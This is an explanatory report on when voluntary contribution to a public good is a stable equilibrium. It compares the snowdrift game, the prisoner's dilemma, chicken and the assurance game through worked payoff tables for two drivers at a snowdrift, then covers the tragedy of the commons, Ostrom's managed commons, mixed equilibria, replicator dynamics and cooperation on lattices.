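# The snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken: when voluntary contribution to a shared good is a stable equilibrium

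## What are a public good, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the snowdrift game?

The snowdrift game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It describes two people who want the same job done and could each do it alone. In the usual story, a blizzard leaves a snowdrift across the road between two drivers on their way home. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. If both shovel, they split the work and both get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both are stuck until spring in the version Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) give in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*.

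In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other shoveled it. But each would also rather do all the shoveling than stay stuck. This second preference separates the game from the prisoner's dilemma, a much more famous game about a similar problem, in which a person who expects no help does best to do nothing too. This difference affects when people will voluntarily provide something useful to everybody.

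### Public goods and common pool resources

The cleared road is a small example of a public good: a good that nobody can keep others from using, and that one person's use does not diminish. The driver who did the digging has no way to close the gap to the one who didn't, and the first car through leaves just as much road for the second. An introduction to social dilemmas, *Short-term self-interest vs long-term collective interest*, gives the example of city parks, which people can enjoy whether or not their taxes went toward the upkeep. (A park on a hot Sunday is a reminder that the second half of the definition holds only up to a point. With enough visitors, people do get in each other's way.)

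Free riding means enjoying a good that others have provided. The economics textbook from CORE Econ gives the example of a kitchen shared by several roommates, where whoever cleans it does the work and everyone gets a clean kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free riding from a worse outcome, in which everyone hopes to benefit from someone else's work, so nobody does any and the good is never produced. Both outcomes are possible when two drivers are stuck at a snowdrift. If both wait in their cars, the road stays blocked. If one digs while the other watches, the road is cleared, and the only remaining problem is that one driver did all the work.

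It is also hard to exclude people from a common pool resource, but use depletes it. Fish are the standard example, since the tuna that one boat lands are gone for every other boat. People are tempted to contribute too little to a public good and to take too much from a common pool resource. The biologist Christoph Hauert makes the same distinction in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, separating social dilemmas in which individuals supply a public resource from those in which they consume one. The second kind includes the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 name for the ruin of a resource that everyone can use freely and without restriction.

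Knowing that something is a public good or a common pool resource is not enough to tell which game its users are in. The game depends on what each person gains and loses from each choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the tragedy of the commons as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. However, *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily the right description of an unregulated commons, and tries chicken and coordination games instead.

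### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Suppose that getting home is worth 300 to each driver and that clearing the drift costs 200 in effort, or 100 each if they share the work. The units don't matter. In general, b is the benefit of the good to each person and c is the full cost of providing it, so here b = 300 and c = 200. A driver's result in each of the four possible cases is the payoff:

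| | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | R = b − c/2 = 200 | S = b − c = 100 |
| **Stay in the car** | T = b = 300 | P = 0 |

The formulas come from Doebeli and Hauert (2005), *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*. A news report, *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation*, gives the same four payoffs for an experiment with real players.

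The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma. T is the "temptation" to withhold while the other player contributes, R is the "reward" when both contribute, P is the "punishment" when both withhold, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for contributing alone. Most of the literature calls the two choices "cooperate" and "defect". This report calls them "contribute" and "withhold" because those words sound less like a moral verdict, and the payoffs in the table don't depend on whether a player is a bad person.

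A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Each column of the table fixes the other driver's choice, so the best response is the row with the larger number in that column. A dominant choice is a best response whatever the others do, so its row has the larger number in both columns. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing their choice alone. Two players may be in a Nash equilibrium that they both dislike and would leave if they could change their choices together.

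The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Silence is the contribution, since it helps the other robber. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

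In Doebeli and Hauert's version of the prisoner's dilemma, contributing costs the contributor c and brings the benefit b only to the other player. With the same values, b = 300 and c = 200, a player who withholds gets 300 instead of 100 if the other contributes, and 0 instead of −200 if the other withholds. Withholding is therefore dominant, and mutual withholding is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 0, although each would get 100 if both contributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players need to know only their own payoffs to reach this outcome. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, a driver's best choice depends on what the other driver is going to do.

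### Four orders of payoff

The order of the payoffs usually matters more than their exact values. Hauert and colleagues start from a social dilemma, in which a group of contributors does better than a group of withholders, but withholders do better than contributors in any group that contains both. They also require that a withholder gains from having a contributor in the group and that a contributor loses from having a withholder in it. For two players, this puts T and R both above P and S. T can be larger or smaller than R, and P larger or smaller than S, which gives four games.

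| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | 300, 100, 0, −200 |
| Snowdrift, chicken | T, R, S, P | 300, 200, 100, 0 |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R, T, P, S | 200, 100, 0, −100 |
| By-product mutualism | R, T, S, P | 400, 300, 100, 0 |

The first two rows differ only in their last two letters. In both games, a player's best outcome is to withhold while the other contributes, and the players would rather all contribute than all withhold. Contributing alone is worse than nobody contributing in the prisoner's dilemma, but better in the snowdrift game.

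Chicken has the same payoff ranking as the snowdrift game. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Swerving is the contribution, since it saves both from a crash. The best result for each driver is to drive straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone and looking like a coward, and finally the crash. Researchers often treat chicken and the snowdrift game as two names for one game, although EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, notes that chicken lacks the snowdrift game's interpretation in terms of cooperation.

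The assurance game swaps the first two letters, so that contributing is the best response to a contributor and withholding is the best response to a withholder. A deeper snowdrift can produce this game. Suppose it takes two shovels to open the road, and one can clear only enough to bring a rescue truck a little sooner, which is worth 100 to each driver. Digging still costs a lone driver 200 and a pair 100 each. Now a driver who expects help should dig (200 against 100), and a driver who expects none should stay put (0 against −100). David Hume described a similar case in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they own in common, and each sees that if he fails to do his part the whole project is off. The players in these examples lack confidence in each other, but neither would be tempted to withhold while the other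 contributed.

The fourth game, by-product mutualism, would arise if each driver's digging opened a separate road worth 300 to each driver. Each would then do better by digging, whatever the other did, and would help the other as a side effect, so the game is hardly a dilemma. Hauert and colleagues still count it as a social dilemma because, when only one driver digs, the idle one ends up better off than the one who digs.

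### Where the stories came from

The prisoner's dilemma was the first of these games to be formalized. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into the equilibrium. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

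Chicken is associated with the study of conflict, above all the Cold War. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policy of the time to a sport played by reckless young men in fast cars, and the comparison is still used. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. They connect the renewed interest in such models with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with talk of a conflict between the United States and China. In this tradition, the players share a disaster that both want to avoid, rather than a public good in the ordinary sense, and each wants the other to make the sacrifice needed to avoid it.

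Biologists call the game with the same order of payoffs the hawk-dove game and trace it to *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973). Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price suspected that this restraint benefits the individual animal, whereas the usual explanation was that it benefits the species. They simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five types of animal, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury.

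The peaceful type in the paper is called "Mouse", not "Dove", and runs from any dangerous attack. The main finding concerns a third type, "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only when provoked. But the results already contain the later two-type game. On average, a Hawk got 80 points against a Mouse, two Mice got 29 each, a Mouse got 19.5 against a Hawk, and two Hawks got −19.5 each. If the Mouse is treated as the contributor, these payoffs are T, R, S and P, respectively.

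The snowdrift game came later, from economics. Hauert and colleagues credit it to Robert Sugden's 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. One argument in the book helps explain why an economist interested in free riding might want a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. In *Free Riders*, a chapter of the later edition, Sugden (2005) observes that neither player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma can really expect a free ride. If the two could make a binding agreement, neither could hold out for anything better than mutual contribution, because their only threat is to refuse to contribute, and then the other player would withhold too. A driver who refuses to dig at the snowdrift has a much better prospect of a free ride, since the other driver still wants to get home.

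In political science, Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, similarly treats chicken and the assurance game, alongside the prisoner's dilemma, as models of how people come to provide public goods. In biology, however, chicken remained mostly a model of fighting until April 2004, when Hauert and Michael Doebeli published a study in *Nature* that used it as a model of cooperation. They reported that letting players interact only with their neighbours, which was known to help contributors in the prisoner's dilemma, could hurt them in the snowdrift game. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary in the same issue, retold the story of the two drivers and gave the name "blizzard game" to the version in which getting home isn't worth the effort of digging alone.

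A year later Doebeli and Hauert argued that the snowdrift game might apply widely in nature and that researchers had neglected it as a model of cooperation. They argued this partly because, as EvoLudo explains, the payoffs of real behaviour are often hard to measure or even rank. A biologist who sees animals or microbes sharing something costly therefore usually cannot tell just by looking whether P or S is the lowest payoff.

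## When does it pay to contribute if nobody else does?

A driver at the snowdrift who expects the other one to dig gets 200 by joining in and 300 by staying in the car. Staying is better by 100, which is this driver's half of the work. The same holds for any drift, since digging always takes some effort. A driver who expects the other one to stay in the car gets 100 by clearing the road alone and 0 by sitting there until spring, so the best response is to dig.

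In the prisoner's dilemma with the same b and c, a player who expects no help would lose 200 by contributing, so withholding is the best response here too. The two games therefore differ only in whether S is larger than P. If it is, a person who expects no help does best to contribute. This requires the good to be worth its full cost to someone who would pay for all of it.

Doebeli and Hauert turn the prisoner's dilemma into the snowdrift game by letting contributors enjoy the good they provide and split its cost, c. Only the first change helps a lone contributor, who has nobody to split the cost with. In their prisoner's dilemma, the whole benefit, b, goes to the other player, so a lone contributor's payoff, S, is −c and a self-interested player withholds however large b is.

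P, the payoff when nobody acts, is zero in these examples, but it can also be a loss. The FAO chapter on unregulated commons describes two small-scale fishermen who each earn 10 and are about to face a fleet of foreign trawlers. If they do nothing, the trawlers will cut their incomes to 2 each. Lobbying the government for protection costs 4, and one of them can do it alone. A lone lobbyist keeps 6, which is less than the 10 that the other fisherman keeps but more than 2. If lobbying cost 9 instead, a lone lobbyist would keep only 1 and would do better not to lobby, even though two fishermen sharing the cost would keep 5.5 each.

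### Where the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The same thing happens on the road if the snow gets heavier. In the table, getting home is always worth 300 to each driver, and only the cost of clearing the drift changes.

| Cost c | T | R | S | P | Best response if the other driver stays in the car | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | Dig | Snowdrift |
| 290 | 300 | 155 | 10 | 0 | Dig | Snowdrift |
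| 310 | 300 | 145 | −10 | 0 | Stay | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | −100 | 0 | Stay | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 700 | 300 | −50 | −400 | 0 | Stay | Neither |

When the cost doubles from 200 to 400, S falls from 100 to −100 and drops below P. The road is still worth clearing, since the drivers would gain 600 between them at a total cost of 400. But neither will clear it alone, and neither will help if the other starts. Taylor and Day called this version the blizzard game.

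The game is a snowdrift game if c is below b and a prisoner's dilemma if c lies between b and 2b. At c = b, a driver who expects no help neither gains nor loses by digging. Above 2b, the cost exceeds the drivers' combined gain, so they are better off leaving the snow. Doebeli and Hauert point out this switch between games in a note to their payoff table. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study both games with one model, in which snow blocks a shared driveway. The paper holds b at 1/2 and sets c at 1/3 for the snowdrift game and 3/4 for the prisoner's dilemma.

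The two middle rows of the table are worth a second look. Between c = 290 and c = 310, hardly anything changes for the drivers as a pair. Their combined gain from a clear road slips from 310 to 290. Yet a driver without help goes from digging to not digging. So a public good can lose its volunteers while it is still nearly as worthwhile as before, simply because the cost has crept past what any one person gets out of it. (Real people don't know b and c to within 10 units, so the edge would be blurrier in practice.)

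### Goods that grow with every contribution

One driver can clear the road alone, and once it is clear, more shoveling adds nothing. Other public goods grow with each contribution, and researchers usually study these with the public goods game.

In one standard version, six players each get $10 and decide privately how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all six, whatever they gave. Each dollar in the pot becomes three dollars, and a sixth of that, 50 cents, goes back to the player who gave it, leaving that player 50 cents poorer. Gifts from the other five make everyone richer, but they don't change the return on this player's own dollar, so giving nothing is the dominant choice.

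This leaves the group much worse off. If all six players give their $10, the pot grows to $180 and each goes home with $30. If nobody gives, each keeps the original $10. A player who gives $10 while the rest give nothing ends up with $5, and the others have $15 each. A player who gives nothing while the other five give everything gets $35, which is $5 more than they would get by joining in.

CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* works through a smaller case with four farmers and an irrigation project. A farmer who contributes pays $10, and the contribution raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. The textbook follows one farmer, Kim:

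| Other farmers who contribute | Kim contributes | Kim withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | $0 |
| 1 | $6 | $8 |
| 2 | $14 | $16 |
| 3 | $22 | $24 |

Kim is always $2 better off not contributing, because she would pay $10 for $8 worth of crops. If all four farmers reason like this, they each end up with nothing instead of the $22 they would each gain if everyone contributed.

These games have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma at the snowdrift. A contribution costs more than the contributor gets back, but less than the group gets. Kim gets back $8 from a $10 contribution, and the group gets $32. In the six-player game, a player gets back 50 cents from a $1 contribution, and the group gets $3. For the drivers, a contribution costs c, which is more than the b the contributor gets back but less than the 2b the two drivers get together.

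Suppose better pipes raise the extra crop from $8 to $12 per farm. Kim now gains $2 by contributing if nobody else does, so S is above P. She also gains $2 by contributing if everybody else does, so all four farmers contribute and the dilemma is gone. The irrigation game can't become a snowdrift game, whatever a contribution costs, because each contribution adds the same amount no matter how many others there are. A snowdrift game requires a contribution to be worth more to the contributor when others haven't made one.

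The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives policing as a large-scale example. If millions of people already pay for a police service, one person may do best to enjoy it without paying. If there is no police service, the same person may find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group. Withholding is then the best response when many others contribute but not when nobody does, so it isn't a dominant strategy. The situation therefore isn't a prisoner's dilemma, even though free riding is still a problem.

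### The herdsman's calculation

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the most famous argument that people will ruin what they share. It has the same form as the irrigation game, except that contributing means taking less. Hardin, a biologist, asks the reader to imagine a pasture open to everyone. For centuries, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle below what the land can support. Then life becomes more settled, and each herdsman considers whether to add another animal.

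The herdsman gets all the money from selling the extra animal, so Hardin puts the gain at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his part is "only a fraction of −1". With ten herdsmen, it would be a tenth, for a net gain of about 0.9. So he adds the animal, and then another, and the other herdsmen make the same calculation.

Taken literally, these numbers don't quite produce a tragedy. If an animal brings its owner 1 and does 1 of damage in total, the group breaks even. For a tragedy, the damage must exceed the gain. Suppose it is 3, shared equally among ten herdsmen. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.3, but the group loses 2 on every extra animal. If all ten herdsmen add one, each gains 1 from his own animal and loses 3 to overgrazing. With ten herdsmen, any damage between 1 and 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10, the owner's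 share of the damage exceeds his gain, so he doesn't add the animal.

According to the online library Econlib, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so "puny and stunted", and gave much the same answer as Hardin later did. Hardin extended the argument to pollution, where people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. A polluter's share of the harm from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it, so the polluter dumps the waste in the river.

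In a prisoner's dilemma, a herdsman adds an animal whatever the others do, even if he knows for certain that they will all hold back. Michael Taylor, the political scientist who wrote *The Possibility of Cooperation*, makes this point to correct the way people often retell the story, with each herdsman overgrazing because the others are going to.

The correction matters because it determines which remedy could work. If the herdsman overgrazed only because he expected others to, he would be in an assurance game, and a credible promise of restraint from the others would be enough to stop him. In a snowdrift game, the same expectation would give him a reason to spare what is left, and the more the others overgrazed, the stronger that reason would be. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma makes his expectations irrelevant, so a promise from the others would not help there.

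Whether a particular pasture or fishery is a prisoner's dilemma depends on an unstated assumption in the calculation, that one more animal does the same damage however crowded the land already is. The FAO chapter describes two fishermen for whom this assumption fails. With one boat each, they earn 4 each. If one of them sends out a second boat, he earns 6 and the other earns 1. If both do, the catch per boat is so poor that each loses 1. A fisherman whose rival has two boats out therefore does better with one (1 against −1), so S is again above P. This is a game of chicken, although people usually treat the setting as a textbook tragedy of the commons.

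### Open access and commons with rules

The main objection to Hardin's argument is that he describes a pasture with what economists call open access, where nobody owns the land and nobody can turn a newcomer away. His herdsmen also never speak to each other. A commons, in the usual sense of the word, belongs to a definite group of people who can keep outsiders off and set rules for one another. Taylor makes this distinction, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that shared a commons of this kind. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, add that Hardin confused a resource, the grass, with a way of governing it. Open access and shared ownership are different ways of governing the grass, and medieval English villages used shared ownership for a very long time.

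Ostrom and other researchers found the same in irrigation projects in India, Nepal and elsewhere, where many farmers maintain the channels that the model predicts they will neglect. They don't always succeed. CORE Econ reports that villages in south India with extreme inequalities of land and caste had more conflicts over water, and that less unequal villages maintained their irrigation systems better.

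Rules work by changing the payoffs. In the example with ten herdsmen, an extra animal brings its owner 0.7 after his share of the damage. If the herdsmen agree on a fine of 1 and actually collect it, adding the animal leaves him 0.3 worse off. Hardin would have accepted this reasoning, since the remedy in his original essay is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He and Ostrom disagree mostly about who can supply the coercion. As Frischmann and colleagues describe it, Hardin saw only two solutions, government regulation and private property, and both depend on the state. The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied often wrote and enforced the rules themselves.

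Enforcing the rules is a public good too, because patrolling a pasture takes time and everyone benefits from it. The FAO chapter lists surveillance among the jobs that may have the payoffs of chicken, in which case one herdsman would rather do all the patrolling than let intruders ruin the grass. Ostrom's explanation of why people enforce rules relied less on self-interest. She found that people would willingly make considerable sacrifices to punish rule-breakers.

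A second part of Ostrom's reply is harder to reconcile with the theory. In laboratory versions of the commons, people who decide separately and anonymously tend to take too much, as Hardin would expect. But in a passage that Frischmann and colleagues quote, Ostrom reports that letting the same kind of group talk face to face between rounds brought the harvest close to the best possible level. Talking doesn't change anybody's payoffs, so overharvesting would still be dominant if players cared only about those payoffs. The result is therefore evidence against that assumption about the players, not against the calculation of which strategy is dominant under it.

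Thirty years after the essay, Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, accepted part of the criticism. Judging from what the critics had written, he said, the "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He still thought ruin was inevitable for an unmanaged commons. The two sides are not so far apart on this narrower claim. *Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, counts large resources that depend on international cooperation, such as big marine ecosystems, among the most difficult to manage. These are also the resources that are hardest to keep people out of, and the herdsman's calculation fits them best.

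### Members who gain enough to pay for everything

Some groups don't need rules, because at least one member will pay for the good even if nobody else does. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged" in 1965. As the FAO chapter explains, he meant a group so small that every member, or at least one, would gain from having the good even after paying its whole cost alone. This is the same S-against-P test, applied to each member. Two drivers who each value getting home at 300 and face a drift that costs 200 to clear are a privileged group, because each would gain 100 by clearing it alone.

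The word "privileged" has since gained a second meaning. Heckathorn (1996) uses "privileged game" for by-product mutualism, where nobody has any incentive to withhold a contribution. Kim and the other farmers are in that position once the better pipes arrive. The drivers aren't, because although each would clear the road alone if necessary, each would much rather the other did it.

Olson's definition needs only one willing member, and members often differ in how much they want the good. Suppose the first driver still values getting home at 300, but the second has a thermos and a good book and values it at only 150. The drift costs 200 to clear, or 100 each if they share. The first driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

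| | The second driver digs | The second driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **The first driver digs** | 200, 50 | 100, 150 |
| **The first driver stays in the car** | 300, −50 | 0, 0 |

The second driver is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by staying in the car whether the first driver digs (150 against 50) or not (0 against −50). The first driver has the payoffs of chicken and would prefer to stay in the car while the other digs. But the first driver can predict that the second won't help, and digging alone gives 100 rather than 0. Taylor discusses this kind of mixed game. In its only equilibrium, the driver who cares more does all the digging, and the one who cares less ends up better off, with 150 against 100.

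Being too poor to contribute can have the same effect as not caring much about the shared good. The FAO chapter gives the example of a very poor user and a richer user of the same natural resource. The poor user is too close to destitution to conserve the resource alone, and so overuses it in any case. The richer user does better to conserve it alone than to let both of them ruin it. Poverty gives the weaker party a kind of power here, because nobody can expect that person to conserve alone.

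Olson's optimism about privileged groups holds up well when there is a single willing member. Taylor objects that a second willing member creates a new problem. If the second driver finishes the book, getting home becomes worth 250 to that driver too. Digging alone would then bring the second driver 50, which is better than nothing, so the first driver can no longer be sure of having to do the job. Both now have a reason to wait for the other to get out first. A clear road is now worth 550 to the pair instead of 450, but it is less certain that anyone will clear it.

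## In what sense is voluntary contribution a stable equilibrium?

If two drivers would each clear the road alone when the other won't dig, it is a Nash equilibrium for either one to dig while the other stays in the car. Neither gains by changing, because each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does. If both dig or both wait, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better by switching alone.

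The game therefore has two pure equilibria, each with a single contributor. Either one is stable once both drivers expect it. But the payoffs don't determine which driver should dig, and if each expects the other to do it, both stay in the car. Drivers who have no way to settle who digs can play a third equilibrium, in which each digs with some probability.

### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose the second driver digs with probability x. The first driver gets 200 from digging if the second also digs and 100 otherwise, for an average of 100 + 100x. Staying in the car gives an average of 300x. The two averages are equal when x is one half, and digging is better only when x is below that. If both drivers dig half the time, each averages 150 whether they dig or stay. Neither can gain by changing, so this is the mixed equilibrium.

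For any b and c, digging pays x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) on average, and staying pays xb. Setting these equal gives x = (b − c)/(b − c/2), which is the same as

x = 1 − c/(2b − c).

With b = 300 and c = 200, the share is 1 − 200/400, or 0.5. It is close to 1 when c is small relative to b and falls to 0 as c approaches b.

### Contributors gain when rare and lose when common

People rarely decide at random whether to dig, but the formula also gives the share of contributors in a large population where some drivers always dig, the rest never do, and pairs meet at random.

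Biologists use replicator dynamics to work out how such a mixture changes. A type of behaviour spreads if the individuals who follow it do better than average, either because they leave more offspring or because others copy them. It declines if they do worse. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, writes this as an equation, which for contributors is

dx/dt = x(f − a),

where x is the share of contributors, f is a contributor's average payoff and a is the average payoff in the whole population. The left side is the speed at which x changes.

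| Share who dig | Average payoff of those who dig | Average payoff of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 30 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 90% | 190 | 270 |

Someone who never digs usually meets another such person and stays stuck when diggers are rare, but nearly always gets home anyway when diggers are common. For these payoffs the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(100 − 200x). The last bracket is positive when x is below one half and negative when it is above, so the population moves toward an even split from either side. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same b and c, contributing always yields 200 less than withholding, so the bracket is −200 at every x and contributors die out.

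The even split is also evolutionarily stable. If everyone digs half the time and a few newcomers always dig, the newcomers average 150 against the residents, just as the residents do against each other. But a resident who meets a newcomer averages 250, while two newcomers who meet get only 200 each, so the newcomers do slightly worse and disappear. Newcomers who never dig also fail, because they get nothing when they meet each other, while a resident who meets one averages 50.

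This stability depends on the drivers all belonging to one population, with no fixed roles of first and second driver. The mixed equilibrium is unstable for two particular people who keep meeting. Suppose each digs half the time, and then the first begins to dig 60% of the time. The second now averages 160 by digging and 180 by staying in the car, and so digs less. That gives the first driver more reason to dig, which gives the second even less. They move away from the mixed equilibrium until they reach a pure one, in which the first always digs and the second never does.

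### Stable, efficient and fair

A stable equilibrium can still be a poor result under replicator dynamics. Hauert points out that selection favours individuals who do better than others, which need not raise the average payoff. When 90% of drivers dig, the average payoff is 198. It falls to 150 as the share of diggers drops to one half.

At the mixed equilibrium, both drivers stay in their cars a quarter of the time, and the road stays blocked. With a single digger, the road is always clear and the drivers get 400 between them, an average of 200. Joint digging also gives them 400. The loss at the mixed equilibrium comes from the times when nobody digs, and it grows quickly as the job gets more expensive:

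| Cost c | Share who dig | Chance that someone clears the road | Average payoff, mixed equilibrium | Average payoff, one digger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 96% | 240 | 250 |
| 200 | 50% | 75% | 150 | 200 |
| 250 | 29% | 49% | 86 | 175 |
| 290 | 6% | 12% | 19 | 155 |

At a cost of 290, either driver would still clear the road alone if sure that the other wouldn't. But if the drivers can't agree on who should do it, the road stays blocked seven times out of eight. The rule from the snowdrift game, that a player does better by contributing if nobody else does, still holds at this cost, but it is of little use because it guarantees only that some contribution survives, and the amount can be tiny.

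When only one driver digs, the digger gets 100 and the idle driver gets 300. The mixed equilibrium is fairer, since everybody averages 150. This holds even if half the population always digs and the other half never does, because the unequal payoffs when the two types meet balance out over many meetings. Those who dig always get home but have to do the work, while those who don't dig avoid the work but are stuck half the time. Joint digging is efficient and fair, giving each driver 200 every time, but it isn't an equilibrium.

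### Is it always a social dilemma?

Doebeli and Hauert call the snowdrift game a social dilemma because the population does worse at its equilibrium than it would if everyone contributed. This is true of the mixed equilibrium, where drivers average 150 instead of 200, but not of the pure equilibria, where only one driver digs. There the drivers average 200, the same as if both dug, because in both cases their combined cost is c and both get home (T + S = 2R = 2b − c).

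The comparison changes if the drivers can't share the cost. Suppose the way out is to walk to the nearest farm for help, which costs each walker 200 in effort whether or not the other comes too. If both walk, each gets 100, for a total of 200. If only one walks, the total is 400. The pair therefore does best when one driver walks and the other waits in the car, since a second walker would waste 200. (R and S are both 100 here, so this is a borderline case of the order T, R, S, P.) At the mixed equilibrium, each driver walks a third of the time and averages 100, the same as if both always walked, so universal contribution is no better than the worst of the three equilibria.

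Teamwork can also make the job easier. If two drivers digging together spend only 60 each, each gets 240 and the total is 480, compared with 400 when one digs alone. Both pure equilibria then also fall short of the best total, so the game is a dilemma whichever equilibrium the drivers reach.

Researchers differ on when the snowdrift game counts as a social dilemma. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, call it one when 2R is larger than T + S. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, study only games that meet this condition. Taken strictly, the condition excludes the ordinary cost-sharing game, where 2R equals T + S. The definition by Hauert, Michor and colleagues includes that game, because it compares contributors with withholders but doesn't require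 mutual contribution to give the highest total payoff.

Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, complains that researchers mostly leave out games in which T + S is the larger total. Stark defines a social dilemma differently, as a game with at least one equilibrium where switching to some other outcome would make one player better off and no one worse off. The snowdrift game qualifies because both drivers would do better digging together than in the mixed equilibrium. But Stark is wrong to say that all of chicken's equilibria are of this kind, since moving from a single digger to joint digging would lower the idle driver's payoff by 100. So whether the drivers are in a dilemma depends on which equilibrium they are likely to reach, as well as on the payoffs.

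### Players who only meet their neighbours

Replicator dynamics assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But neighbours meet the same few people repeatedly, so researchers also study populations on a grid. Each player plays against those in adjacent squares, then compares their own total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour did better.

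In the prisoner's dilemma, contributors who would otherwise die out can survive on a grid by forming compact clusters, where most of their neighbours also contribute and withholders can exploit them only along the edge. Doebeli and Hauert considered this conclusion unambiguous in 2005, but the grid helps only when the cost is small relative to the benefit. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, found that contributors with eight neighbours each die out once the cost exceeds about 15% of the benefit. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, put the limit at about 2% for four neighbours and little randomness in whom players copy. For a benefit of 300, those limits are about 45 and 6, far below the cost of 200 in the running example.

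Whether contributors persist also depends on how players are replaced. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, explain that contributors can persist if a randomly chosen player dies and the best-performing neighbour fills the gap. They don't persist if the most successful player in the whole population reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, because many of the neighbours in a cluster of contributors are already contributors, so the cluster's success does little to spread it.

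In the snowdrift game, the grid that Hauert and Doebeli studied in 2004 helps contributors when c is small relative to b, but at moderate and high values of c it lowers their share below the well-mixed level of 1 − c/(2b − c). Contributors persist in a well-mixed population because it pays to do the opposite of what others do. On a grid, the same incentive leads players inside a compact block of contributors to stop contributing, so contributors end up in thin, branching strands with withholders along both sides.

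Fu and colleagues watched this happen on a grid of 40,000 players, all withholders except for a block of 25 contributors in the middle. The result depended on the ratio c/(2b − c). Below 0.35, the contributors spread as one connected mass with scattered withholders inside it. Between 0.35 and 0.7, a range that includes the running example at 0.5, they broke up into small branching clusters and met withholders more often than each other. Above about 0.78, they died out.

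On the grid, a lone contributor with eight neighbours clears eight roads alone and gets 8(b − c). Each neighbour gets b from the contributor and nothing from anyone else. The contributor can survive only if 8(b − c) is at least b, so the cost can be at most seven-eighths of the benefit. With b = 300, that limit is 262.5. At a cost of 270, contributors would make up 18% of a well-mixed population, but there would be none on the grid.

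Even so, contributors on the same kind of grid survive at higher costs in the snowdrift game (up to 87.5% of the benefit) than in the prisoner's dilemma (up to about 15%). The grid hurts them in the snowdrift game only compared with how well they do in that game without it.

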